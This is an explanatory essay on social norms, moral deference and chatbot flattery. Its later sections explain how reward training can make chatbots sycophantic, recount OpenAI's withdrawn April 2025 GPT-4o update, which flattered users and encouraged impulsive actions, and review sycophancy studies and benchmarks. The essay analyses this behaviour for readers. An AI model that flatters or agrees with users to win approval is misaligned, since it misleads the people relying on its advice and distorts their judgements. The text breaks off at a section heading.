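Observers in such a game could have a reason to go easier on selfish players. Someone who invests while everyone else keeps their money pays for the others and gets little back, so it may be unfair to demand that she invest. The number of people who contribute may therefore affect whether keeping the money is wrong. Stealing a lunch from the office fridge is different, because the owner goes just as hungry even if everyone steals lunches.

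The two sets of results also differ in how settled people's views already were. Most adults have had a view about theft since childhood, and participants in the studies by Deutchman and colleagues had rated it a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to stand by their rating. Few people have a settled view on how much a stranger should invest in a laboratory game. Learning that something is common probably influences people more when they have not yet made up their minds.

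### A court ruling on marriage

Outside the laboratory, people can also change their beliefs about what others think without changing their own views. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around June 2015, when the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought support for same-sex marriage was more widespread than they had before, but their own attitudes did not change.

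In a separate experiment, though, presenting a favourable ruling as likely shifted both perceived norms and personal attitudes (Tankard and Paluck). People who answer a survey minutes after reading about a ruling have it fresh in mind, whereas those in the longer study had been hearing arguments about marriage for years.

A change in perceived norms could still have effects even if people's own moral views stay the same. Someone who now believes that most people disagree with her may stop sharing her opinion. Her silence makes the opinion look rarer than it is, and her children might then grow up rarely hearing it.

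### News of a trend

A descriptive norm works against anyone who wants to change a majority habit. Most people eat meat, so telling someone how many do is unlikely to persuade them to stop. In *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (2017), the psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Greg Walton instead told people how others' behavior was changing. They ran five experiments, three online and two in the field, and four of the five were about meat.

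The best-known study took place in a campus café. People in line read either that some people "limit how much meat they eat" or that some people "are starting to limit how much meat they eat". Nobody asked them to eat less meat or told them why they should. Stanford's *Changing behaviors may be easier when people see norms changing* reports that 34% of those who read about a change ordered a meal without meat, compared with 17% of the others.

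The other field experiment used signs in the laundry rooms of Stanford's graduate residences during a drought. Over three weeks, the number of loads fell by about 10% where the sign said that most residents used full loads, and by nearly 30% where it said that residents were changing and most now used full loads. The number did not change in rooms without a sign. All the signs also asked residents to help save water, so this experiment did not test the effect of describing the trend without a request.

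Sparkman and Walton offer two explanations for the results on meat. One is preconformity, in which people expect a behaviour to become normal and adopt it in advance. The other is that people infer from the change that eating less meat matters to others, since people rarely give up a habit without a motive. Neither explanation requires diners to think that eating meat is wrong. The café experiment measured lunch orders, and a customer might choose a meatless dish out of curiosity.

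The result has been hard to repeat. *Dynamic Norms and Food Choice* (2021) is subtitled as reflections on a failure. In *Shifting norms, static behaviour*, Aldoh (2024) reported a larger test, run with Paul Sparks and Peter Harris on 1,294 British participants. It was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before any data existed and the team could not adjust its predictions to fit the results.

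Participants read that meat reduction was either rising or stable, with or without a visual cue, while a control group did no task. The planned messages appear in the reviews published with *Can dynamic norm information reduce indicators of meat consumption?* (Chambers, 2022). Both said that 33% of British people had managed to eat less meat in 2020. One said this figure had risen every year for five years, and the other said it was roughly the same as before.

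The trend message did no better than the stable one on attitudes to meat, interest in eating less or intentions to do so, either immediately or a week later. The evidence on how much meat people said they ate was inconclusive. Adding the visual cue made the trend message more effective at first but did not improve the changes over the following week. *No short-term benefit of a dynamic norm intervention*, from Peer Community in Registered Reports, has the same conclusion in its title.

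One reviewer had objected that the planned message described a past rise without suggesting it would continue, so readers might take it for a passing fashion. If preconformity drives the effect, this could explain the disappointing result. But preregistered field trials at several sites also found no evidence that trend messages reduce meat consumption. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a blog post by a co-author of a 2025 meta-analysis on reducing meat consumption, describes the effects in this literature as small and mostly null. The doubling of meatless orders in one café is therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of such messages.

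### Trends in what people think

Most of these messages describe behaviour, but a Dutch experiment with 492 meat-eating students tested messages about the belief that eating more plant-based meals is the single biggest way to reduce our environmental impact. Students read a poster stating that a minority of fellow students held this belief, that their number was growing, or both, while a control poster made neither claim. On a seven-point scale, students who read both statements agreed with the belief more than those who read only that a minority held it (4.19 against 3.59). No other pair of groups differed reliably, so learning that the belief was spreading may only have offset the discouraging effect of learning that few students held it.

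Students who had read about the trend also gave slightly more support to policies such as making half of all canteen meals plant-based (4.77 against 4.46). They were no more likely to click on a link to learn more about plant-based food.

*Following the trend or resisting the change*, Eraslan's 2024 thesis at Keele University, reports much more consistent effects on politics. In nine main experiments, adults in Britain read passages on issues such as environmentalism and refugee rights. Some passages said that support was growing substantially, some said only how widespread it was, and some didn't mention it. Reading that support was growing made people more willing to back policies, take collective action and give money, and moved some towards political action that went against their original views.

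The difficulty of changing eating habits does not seem to explain the contrast with meat, because Aldoh found no benefit even for attitudes and interest, which participants could change without eating differently. People may have firmer opinions about their own diet than about refugee policy, or the stronger wording about substantial growth may have helped. Until other researchers repeat the political experiments under a plan fixed in advance, the results on meat are a reason to treat the political findings with caution. People can also back a cause that seems to be winning without having changed their minds about whether it is just.

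### When the figure turns out to be false

Suppose a chatbot tells Anna that a third of her country has given up factory-farmed meat, and she becomes firmer in her view. She then learns that the figure was invented. If she had treated it as evidence, her view should go back to where it was.

A student thesis at Radboud University, *Impact of the correction of social norms on moral judgment* (2025), comes close to testing this. In it, 94 participants rated four moral dilemmas three times: before seeing any figure, after reading that between 65% and 84% of people agreed with a judgement, and after a correction. The correction significantly changed their ratings. However, it replaced the false majority figure with a minority figure of between 15% and 26%, so participants may have followed the second number as they had followed the first. A better test would withdraw the figure without replacing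 it and compare the final ratings with those of people who had never seen one.

Research on other kinds of belief gives some reason to doubt that withdrawing a false claim is enough to undo its effect. In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people made-up scores on a task of telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then explained that the scores had nothing to do with performance. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores did. One common explanation is that participants had already thought of reasons why they might be good or bad at the task, and still believed those reasons after the correction.

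The same could happen to Anna. After reading the false figure, she might wonder what had put so many people off and look up how sows are kept. She would then have a reason for her view that did not depend on how many people shared it, so correcting the figure would not remove that reason. If only the number had persuaded her and she kept her view after the correction, she would have no reason left for it.

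## Is it rational to adopt a moral view because most people hold it?

If a third of the country really had given up factory-farmed meat, Anna might have had some reason to take notice. In practical matters, people are often right to treat others' answers as evidence, even when they don't know how the others reached them. A swimmer who sees everyone else hurrying out of the sea is wise to get out before asking why. Moral deference extends this habit to moral questions. It means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without understanding the reasons for it.

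### What a majority adds

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. It also assumes that members are right or wrong independently, so learning that one is right doesn't make it more likely that another is. If both assumptions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

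With 101 people who are each right with probability 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time. On average, 55 or 56 of them are right. That number typically varies by about five in either direction, so it falls below the 51 needed for a majority only about one time in six. With 1,001 such people, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time.

The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single member when each member is slightly worse than a coin toss. If each of the 101 people is right with probability 0.45, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger crowd does even worse. Someone who knows only that most people hold a moral view therefore can't tell whether that agreement is evidence for the view or against it.

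Condorcet's reasoning also requires a correct answer that the vote doesn't create, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), that answer could rest on standards a society constructed before the vote, and need not be a fact of the kind physicists study.

### Were past moral majorities right?

There is no agreed list of correct answers to moral questions, so we can't directly count how often people get them right. But we can look at cases where the majority view reversed. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. In 2021, 94% did. Unless something happened in between to make such marriages morally acceptable, one of the two majorities was wrong. Under Condorcet's premises, a national majority would almost never be wrong, so at least one premise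 must have failed.

Reversals are memorable, though, and they are a biased sample. The majority is presumably right that robbing a neighbour is wrong, but pollsters rarely ask about that. People's reliability probably varies widely between moral questions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for this. It requires only that circumstances that help people judge well be more common than circumstances that mislead them.

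Suppose that on 70% of questions the circumstances are helpful and each person is right with probability 0.6, while on the other 30% they are misleading and each person is right with probability 0.4. One person is then right 54% of the time. The majority of a huge crowd is right about 70% of the time, because it gets nearly all of the first kind right and nearly all of the second kind wrong. The majority does better than a single person, but adding more people won't take it past 70%.

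Anna therefore has to ask which kind of question she is facing. A majority seems more likely to be wrong if its members benefit from the practice they are judging and those who suffer from it have no say. Slavery fits that description, and so does factory farming, since most people eat meat and pigs have no say. Anna therefore can't assume that each person's chance of being right about meat is above one half, though the majority may still be right, because people can benefit from a practice that is acceptable. The majority's view is also unclear, since many people who buy factory-farmed meat say they dislike the farms.

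### Counting voices that are not independent

Suppose instead that Anna has good grounds to trust people on this question. She asks ten of them whether factory farming is wrong. Each is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true, and they judge independently. Seven say that it is wrong and three that it isn't. Each voice on one side multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each voice on the other side divides them by 1.5. The three dissenters cancel three of the seven, which leaves four:

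1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.06

If Anna started at even odds, they are now about five to one, and the probability that factory farming is wrong is about 0.84.

Now suppose that all ten read the same newspaper column and repeat its view. Their ten-to-nil agreement looks more impressive than seven to three, but it is only as reliable as the columnist. If she is right 60% of the time, the probability that they are right is 0.60. It would be about 0.98 if all ten had reached the same view independently.

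Most crowds fall somewhere between these two cases. People don't have to copy each other for their judgements to be linked. They may have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts at school, and a secret ballot would not remove that connection. If n people hold opinions with an average correlation of r between any two of them, a standard formula gives the number of independent people they are worth:

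effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from how much a crowd's average opinion varies by chance. For n independent people, the variance of the average is 1/n of the variance for one person. A correlation of r between people's opinions multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the average varies as much as that of a smaller independent group.

| Average correlation | Ten voices count as | 1,000 voices count as |
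|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between people's opinions (r) is 0.2, the first ten opinions count as much as between three and four independent ones, and the next 990 add less than one and a half. The total can't rise above 1 ÷ r, which is five, however many more people join.

Even when people mostly think for themselves, their judgments can have a correlation of 0.2. In a model from 1989 that the encyclopedia entry mentions, each member of a group copies an opinion leader with some probability. If everyone copies the leader 45% of the time and otherwise judges independently, the correlation between any two followers is 0.45 squared, or about 0.2. A thousand such people count as about five independent ones, and even that may overstate the crowd's reliability. If the leader and the followers are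 each right with probability 0.55, the majority of a large crowd nearly always sides with the leader, so it too is right only about 55% of the time, compared with 59% for a majority of five independent people.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly has examined the argument from common consent, one of the oldest arguments from agreement, which holds that God probably exists because most people in most societies have believed in a god. He takes it more seriously than most philosophers now do, but stresses that the number of believers is weak evidence unless they came to the belief independently. If a million people believe because their ancestors all learned the belief from the same few missionaries, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the fact that the missionaries believed it.

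Moral agreement is better evidence when people reached it independently. A rule against killing one's neighbours that arose in many societies with little contact has better support than a custom with as many followers in a single country. But evolution may have given people everywhere the same inclination because it helped groups survive, in which case the societies were less independent than they look.

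### Is it all right to take someone's word on a moral question?

Even if other people are reliable, many philosophers think there is something wrong with letting them settle a moral question for you. Their standard example, from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is close to Anna's case. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

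Few people would have objected if Eleanor had asked her friend whether animals can suffer. Sarah McGrath called this contrast between factual and moral deference *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). If the friend knows the answer to the moral question, Eleanor seems to gain knowledge by trusting her, and it is odd to call that a mistake.

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) answers that Eleanor gains knowledge but not understanding. To understand why something is wrong, a person must be able to follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She must also be able to draw the verdict from the reasons, give the reasons for the verdict, and do both in similar new cases. People develop these abilities through practice rather than by hearing a verdict. Eleanor can't work out whether her friend's verdict covers oysters, or a pig that lived outdoors and died painlessly.

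Hills also thinks that understanding affects the moral worth of an action. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right has acted correctly, but on her view his action lacks moral worth because he didn't do it for the reasons that make it right.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people take moral advice constantly and are often right to. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. Their own interest in the answer could bias them however long they think about it, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. People may also defer to others who are better at spotting a certain kind of wrong. For example, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it would do well to believe the women who point it out.

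Sliwa offers a different explanation of what goes wrong in the troubling cases. Some involve people who should not have needed to ask, such as a man on a shore who phones a friend to find out whether saving a drowning child is worth a ruined suit. In others, the person is avoiding responsibility or trying to fit in. Eleanor's mistake is that she asked only one friend about a question on which thoughtful, well-informed people disagree. If she had asked someone else, she might have come to believe the opposite. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a painting that may or may not be a Monet. If the experts are divided and he can't tell which of them is right, he can't settle the question by picking one, even though it isn't a moral question.

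Hills accepts that these factors explain part of the unease but doubts they explain all of it. People who hesitate to defer often think it is important to work the question out for themselves. Worries about reliability or disagreement don't explain that belief, since those worries apply equally to their own judgement.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Hills holds that trusting a moral verdict without knowing the reasons for it is usually less than ideal, but not always unacceptable, and that some people would do better to find a good adviser and follow her. Similarly, the blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that the value of understanding is a reason to want more than testimony, but not a reason to reject it. Eleanor can believe her friend and still look for the reasons later.

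McGrath raises a separate worry about finding reliable advisers. People can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but they can test a supposed moral expert only by using their own moral judgement, because they have no independent access to the moral facts. Sliwa answers that people also trust one another's mathematics and eyesight without an independent check, and that if the lack of a check ruled out trusting a friend, it would rule out trusting oneself too. This seems right up to a point, but a mathematician can usually produce a proof that other mathematicians accept, and there is no comparable way to settle disputes about meat.

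The debate continues. In the abstract of her August 2026 talk, *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) defends the view that someone who purely defers cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Besides Sliwa, her opponents include Williamson, who in 2025 attributed the unease about pure deference to a local cultural taste for autonomy that calls for therapy more than a theory. McGrath also tests the competing explanations on cases involving artificial moral advisers.

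In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. If Anna has a 60% chance of being right about a decision and her adviser has an 80% chance, relying on her own judgement doubles her risk of acting wrongly. If she refused to ask because she wanted credit for working it out herself, she would be putting her own moral record ahead of the pigs.

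Enoch's argument is strongest when Anna can identify the better judge, and it applies more directly to her actions than to her beliefs. She can give up bacon as a precaution while still undecided, because hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to eat lentils instead.

Most of this debate concerns deference to a single adviser, and deferring to a majority is somewhat different. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the suspicion of moral deference to the oddness of deferring to a peer, someone about as well placed to judge as oneself. But several independent peers can outweigh one person's judgement even if none is an expert, as in the example of the seven and the three. A large survey also avoids the element of chance in Eleanor's choice of friend, because it will give much the same result whoever conducts it. That result may still be wrong if most people share a bias.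 A head count also can't provide the understanding that Hills values, because it contains no reasons.

### Is a trend better evidence than a level?

Surveys can measure how many people hold a view or how many have recently moved towards it, and the second figure may be more informative. Most people who think it fine to eat meat grew up thinking so, and if they have never examined the belief, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the fact that their parents held it. When someone abandons the view she was raised with, something must have prompted the change. If many people changed their minds after seeing how sows live, the trend would reflect evidence that the earlier majority lacked.

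Imitation can produce the same trend. Suppose people state their views one after another, and each has a private impression that is right 60% of the time. If the first two agree, the third does best to join them even when her own impression points the other way, because their two impressions outweigh her one. The fourth knows the third would have joined them regardless, so he learns nothing from her view and does the same. A thousand people could end up on one side this way, each reasoning correctly, based on two impressions that would justify a probability of only about 0.69 if both sides started out equally likely.

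A trend, like a repeated claim, is evidence for a view only if it would have been less likely had the view been wrong. It would help Anna to know whether people changed their minds after learning something specific, and whether those who knew the most about farming changed first. Similar shifts in countries that take little notice of each other would be stronger evidence than a rapid shift within one social circle. Some causes of a trend don't involve anyone changing their mind for a moral reason. For example, older people die, and cheaper plant-based food makes it easier to disapprove of meat.

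A moral view can be badly wrong even when it gains support among educated people who cite evidence. In the early twentieth century, many scientists and reformers came to support eugenics, and about thirty American states passed laws allowing the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit.

People today judge successful moral movements by standards that those movements helped to establish, so the trends that won will tend to look right. Looking back at them is therefore not a fair test of trends either. Telling Anna that more and more people are giving up meat gives her none of the information she would need to judge that trend.

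### When would a chatbot's verdict be worth following?

Anna might accept a chatbot's verdict on factory farming because it has more information about farms than she does. In the podcast interview *Are there moral experts?*, McGrath calls this impure moral deference, since it rests on the adviser's better knowledge of non-moral facts. Anna could check many of those facts elsewhere. Pure deference would mean accepting the verdict because the chatbot is better at moral judgement, and this would be sound only under demanding conditions.

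The first concerns reliability. The chatbot must be more likely to call factory farming wrong if factory farming is wrong than if it isn't. A chatbot that supports whichever side its user leans towards fails this condition. Getting easy questions right is not enough, since a chatbot could condemn robbery every time and still do no better than chance on factory farming.

It is also unclear what it would mean for the chatbot to have a track record on such questions. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating these systems as human, language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and lack a stable standpoint of their own. If a different wording of the question would have produced the opposite verdict, Anna is in Eleanor's position, since the answer she got depended on the wording just as Eleanor's depended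 on which friend she happened to ask.

Anna also cannot safely judge the chatbot's reliability by how thoughtful its explanation sounds. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment up to general principles. Some models produced high-stage justifications for low-stage choices, so their explanations were a poor guide to how they had chosen. A good explanation could still help Anna, but only if she assessed it herself, and then she would no longer be deferring.

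The second condition is that a new opinion must be independent of those she has already counted. Suppose the seven-to-three split has brought her confidence to 0.84, and she then consults a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent of theirs, its agreement with the majority multiplies the odds by four and raises her confidence to about 0.95. But if it only summarises what those ten people wrote, her confidence should stay at 0.84.

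In the chatbot's favor, it doesn't eat bacon, so it lacks one source of bias that Anna and most of her friends share. Sliwa's couple chose their adviser for this sort of detachment. But the chatbot's developers trained it on text written largely by people who eat bacon, so it may have picked up their bias anyway.

Anna would also need reason to think that the chatbot meets these conditions. Sliwa suggests several ways to come to trust a human adviser, such as having seen her judge well before, asking her related questions, or hearing a recommendation from someone trustworthy. Anna could try all of these with a chatbot, but they would provide weaker evidence if it adjusts its answers to her, because she could then easily mistake agreement with her own judgement for good judgement.

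People may not make these checks. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied how people revise moral judgements after advice from language models. They distinguish being convinced by a model's reasons, which can help users grow morally, from deferring to the model, which can prevent or even reverse that growth. In the first of three studies, which used everyday moral dilemmas, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found the models just as persuasive.

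Hills and McGrath would object to deferring to a chatbot even if its moral judgement were better than any person's. Anna might follow its verdict and give up bacon without being able to say what was wrong with eating it. Enoch could reply that she had reduced her risk of doing wrong, and that she could ask the chatbot to explain.

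## Why do flattery and agreement work on people, and why do chatbots supply them?

Anna might also accept a chatbot's verdict because she likes the chatbot, and people tend to like those who praise them and agree with them. Psychologists had studied this effect in offices, shops and laboratories for decades before flattery by chatbots became a concern.

### Ingratiation between people

The social psychologist Edward Jones published the first long study of ingratiation in 1964. According to Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, whether a compliment or favour counts as ingratiation depends on the motive behind it. Helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation only if the helper hopes to gain something by it, such as borrowing her car later. He may not be aware of this motive himself.

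Jones thought that agreement wins more favour when the speaker seems to have changed his mind, because the listener then concludes that he values her opinion. A chatbot that sets out both sides of a question and then comes round to the user's view follows the same pattern.

Onlookers usually notice when an employee flatters his boss, because they can see that he depends on her. The boss is slower to notice because she wants the compliments to be true. Jones described this as a kind of conspiracy in which both people feel good and neither wants to look too closely. Anna's conversation with a chatbot has no onlookers. She also can't see any reason for it to flatter her, although the company that runs it presumably wants her to come back.

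*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled existing research and found that ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly larger effect on how much they liked him. The results varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the person judging was its target or only an observer. They also varied with whether the ingratiator was dealing with a superior, a subordinate or an equal. Agreement seems to come more naturally from subordinates, and praise from superiors. A chatbot can plausibly offer both, because people treat it as an assistant but also ask it for expert advice.

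Flattery can work even on people who see through it. In 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta published experiments on insincere flattery in marketing. In one, 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store, according to HKUST, the researchers' university in Hong Kong. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* describes an advertisement that praised readers' sense of style, which most participants recognised as an attempt to sell them clothes.

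The researchers compared participants' immediate reaction to the store (their implicit attitude) with their considered opinion of it (their explicit attitude). The immediate reaction was more favourable and better predicted how likely participants said they were to shop there. According to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, the favourable reaction persisted alongside the considered opinion, which participants had corrected for the flattery.

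In experiments on attitudes to a shop, flattery had more effect on people's immediate reactions if they had just written about a part of their personality they would like to change, and less if they had written about a trait they valued. Flattery therefore seems to appeal to people's wish to feel good about themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about a habit that makes her feel guilty may be in a similar position to the self-critical participants. However, changing a moral view may be harder than changing an attitude to a shop.

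### From liking a speaker to sharing a view

Disagreeing with someone is less comfortable when we like them, even though liking them doesn't require accepting their opinions. The psychologist Fritz Heider developed this idea into balance theory in the 1940s. If Anna opposes factory farming but likes a speaker who defends it, she can ease the tension by liking him less or moving closer to his view. She may also check his claims less carefully than she would a stranger's.

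Flattery probably affects agreement less than it affects liking, so even a large effect on liking may change a person's views only slightly. As an invented example, suppose a compliment raises Anna's liking for a speaker by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of liking raises her agreement with him by a fifth of a standard deviation. Her agreement then rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

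Agreement and flattery also affect people's views differently. If Anna is inclined to think factory farming is wrong, a chatbot that agrees with her can make her more certain, but it gives her no reason to switch sides. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which a validating chatbot made people's political attitudes slightly more extreme and more certain.

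Flattery doesn't depend on what the person already thinks. A speaker could praise Anna for her open mind and then argue for a view she has never held. She might find the argument harder to dismiss, because dismissing it would make her feel less open-minded.

### Praise from a computer

People can respond to praise even when they know that its source hasn't assessed them. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave one group praise they believed was sincere, a second group praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and a third group generic feedback.

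People who received the empty praise were in a better mood than those who got generic feedback, and they rated their own performance, the interaction and the computer more favourably. Their responses were similar to those of people who thought the praise was sincere. But with only about 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of praise. The results also do not show whether praise made anyone more willing to accept the computer's opinions.

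Fogg and Nass concluded in 1997 that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz used a text-based conversation to challenge the broader idea that people treat computers the way they treat other people. But chatbots can now tailor praise to what the user has just written, which may make it more convincing than the stock feedback Fogg and Nass used.

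### How training comes to reward agreement

A chatbot can become a flatterer without anyone intending it. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They have the model write several replies to the same message and ask people which they like best. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

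Suppose the model writes two equally accurate and clear replies to Anna, one of which agrees with her, and people choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. Reward models commonly link preferences to scores with this formula:

chance of preferring reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A preference of 55% corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 between the scores. The final stage of training favours high scores but usually includes a penalty for departing too far from the original model. If training finds the best balance between the two, the odds that the chatbot agrees with Anna are:

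odds after training = odds before training × e^(score gap ÷ strength of penalty)

With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time would now agree about 88% of the time. Real training uses many signals and doesn't reach this ideal balance, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a chatbot.

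People comparing two answers to an arithmetic problem can mark down the one that repeats the user's mistake. Answers to moral questions are harder to check, so an agreeable one may be more likely to get a high rating.

Developers also have commercial incentives to make chatbots agreeable. Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that people's attraction to validating chatbots encourages developers to train models that validate them. Making a chatbot friendlier may also make it more sycophantic, as the title of an April 2026 *Nature* paper suggests: *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (cited in *Pander Score*, 2026).

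Researchers had noticed the problem before chatbots were widely used for personal advice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues gave five AI assistants free-form tasks to test whether they matched users' views, gave way to them on factual matters or copied their mistakes, and found sycophancy in all five.

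### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of training making a chatbot too agreeable. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the updated GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals affects how the model behaves. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

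In OpenAI's early assessment, the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The extra signal from users' ratings probably made the problem worse. Memory also contributed in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it generally increases sycophancy. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the training. If users were rewarding flattery, a good result could just mean that the model had become better at flattering them.

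Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and the company changed the system prompt that night to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

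OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and allow concerns about a model's personality to block a release even if users liked it. It also promised to refine its training methods and system prompts to make models less sycophantic. The account is unusually detailed, but it comes from the company itself. It also can't show how much of the problem came from the user ratings, because it doesn't include an experiment that removed one change at a time.

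### Is sycophancy declining?

How sycophantic a chatbot appears depends partly on what researchers count as sycophancy. Iyer describes SycEval, a 2025 test of how readily chatbots change their answers to mathematical and medical questions when users object. It found sycophancy in 58% of interactions, with the highest rate in Google's Gemini, but that figure includes cases where the chatbot corrected a wrong answer. ELEPHANT, a test of how much chatbots validate the image users want to have of themselves, ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic model.

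*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared language models by release date. Every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, and on average agreed with users and flattered them. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the trend is not statistically significant. The study also measured ordinary chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, whose average sycophancy was higher than that of about 65% of the models in the comparison.

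Developers report more progress. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-check of company announcements, says that Anthropic measured 70–85% less sycophancy in its Claude 4.5 models than in the earlier Opus 4.1, and that OpenAI reported substantial improvements in GPT-5. These are the companies' figures for their own models, and they don't show that sycophancy is falling across the industry.

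Even a large average reduction in sycophancy could leave a problem with personal advice. Anthropic reported in 2026, in a passage quoted on Willison's blog, that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It described these two subjects as exceptions. Conversations about relationships often involve questions about who was in the wrong, so agreement could affect moral judgements.

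### When people notice a yes-man

Flattery can backfire if it becomes too obvious. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied a chatbot's compliments independently of its agreement with the user. They assigned 224 people in the United States to discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. All four began with a balanced overview. Two then adapted to the user's opinion, while the other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one complimented the user and the other spoke neutrally.

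Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how authentic the chatbot seemed. The questions included whether it seemed insincere or was pretending in order to please them. The table gives the average ratings, where higher means more authentic.

| Chatbot's manner | Adapted to the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

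Agreeing with users made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. People tended to trust a chatbot more when it seemed more authentic. In written comments, 26 people who had used the chatbot that both complimented and agreed with them expressed scepticism about it. One compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously.

Although compliments reduced trust in some respects, they also made the chatbot seem more like a social companion, which went with greater trust. Some participants also liked a complimentary chatbot that challenged them. One said it had validated her side and still got her thinking. In such cases, praise might make someone more open to a new view.

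The differences in authenticity were small. Participants also noticed little difference in manner between the chatbots, rating the complimentary ones 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The neutral chatbots also spoke more formally, so compliments alone may not explain the results. Sun and Wang's evidence that authenticity affected trust comes from correlations between ratings in the same survey.

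The conversations did not change participants' average attitude to driverless cars. Among people who started with a positive or negative view, 73% of those who used the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened that view, compared with 57% of those who used the neutral, balanced one. But the average change in attitude was no larger with the agreeing chatbots, so these percentages are weak evidence that agreement hardened people's views.

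Distrust of the yes-man chatbot may not fully protect people. Chan and Sengupta's shoppers also dismissed the flattery when they thought about it, but their immediate reactions remained favourable. Sun and Wang asked only for considered ratings, so they could have missed a similar effect.

Agreement without compliments may be harder to recognise as sycophancy. One man who used the neutral, agreeing chatbot thought it agreed with him because he was making good points, not because it was programmed to.

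## Does an agreeable chatbot change its user's moral judgements?

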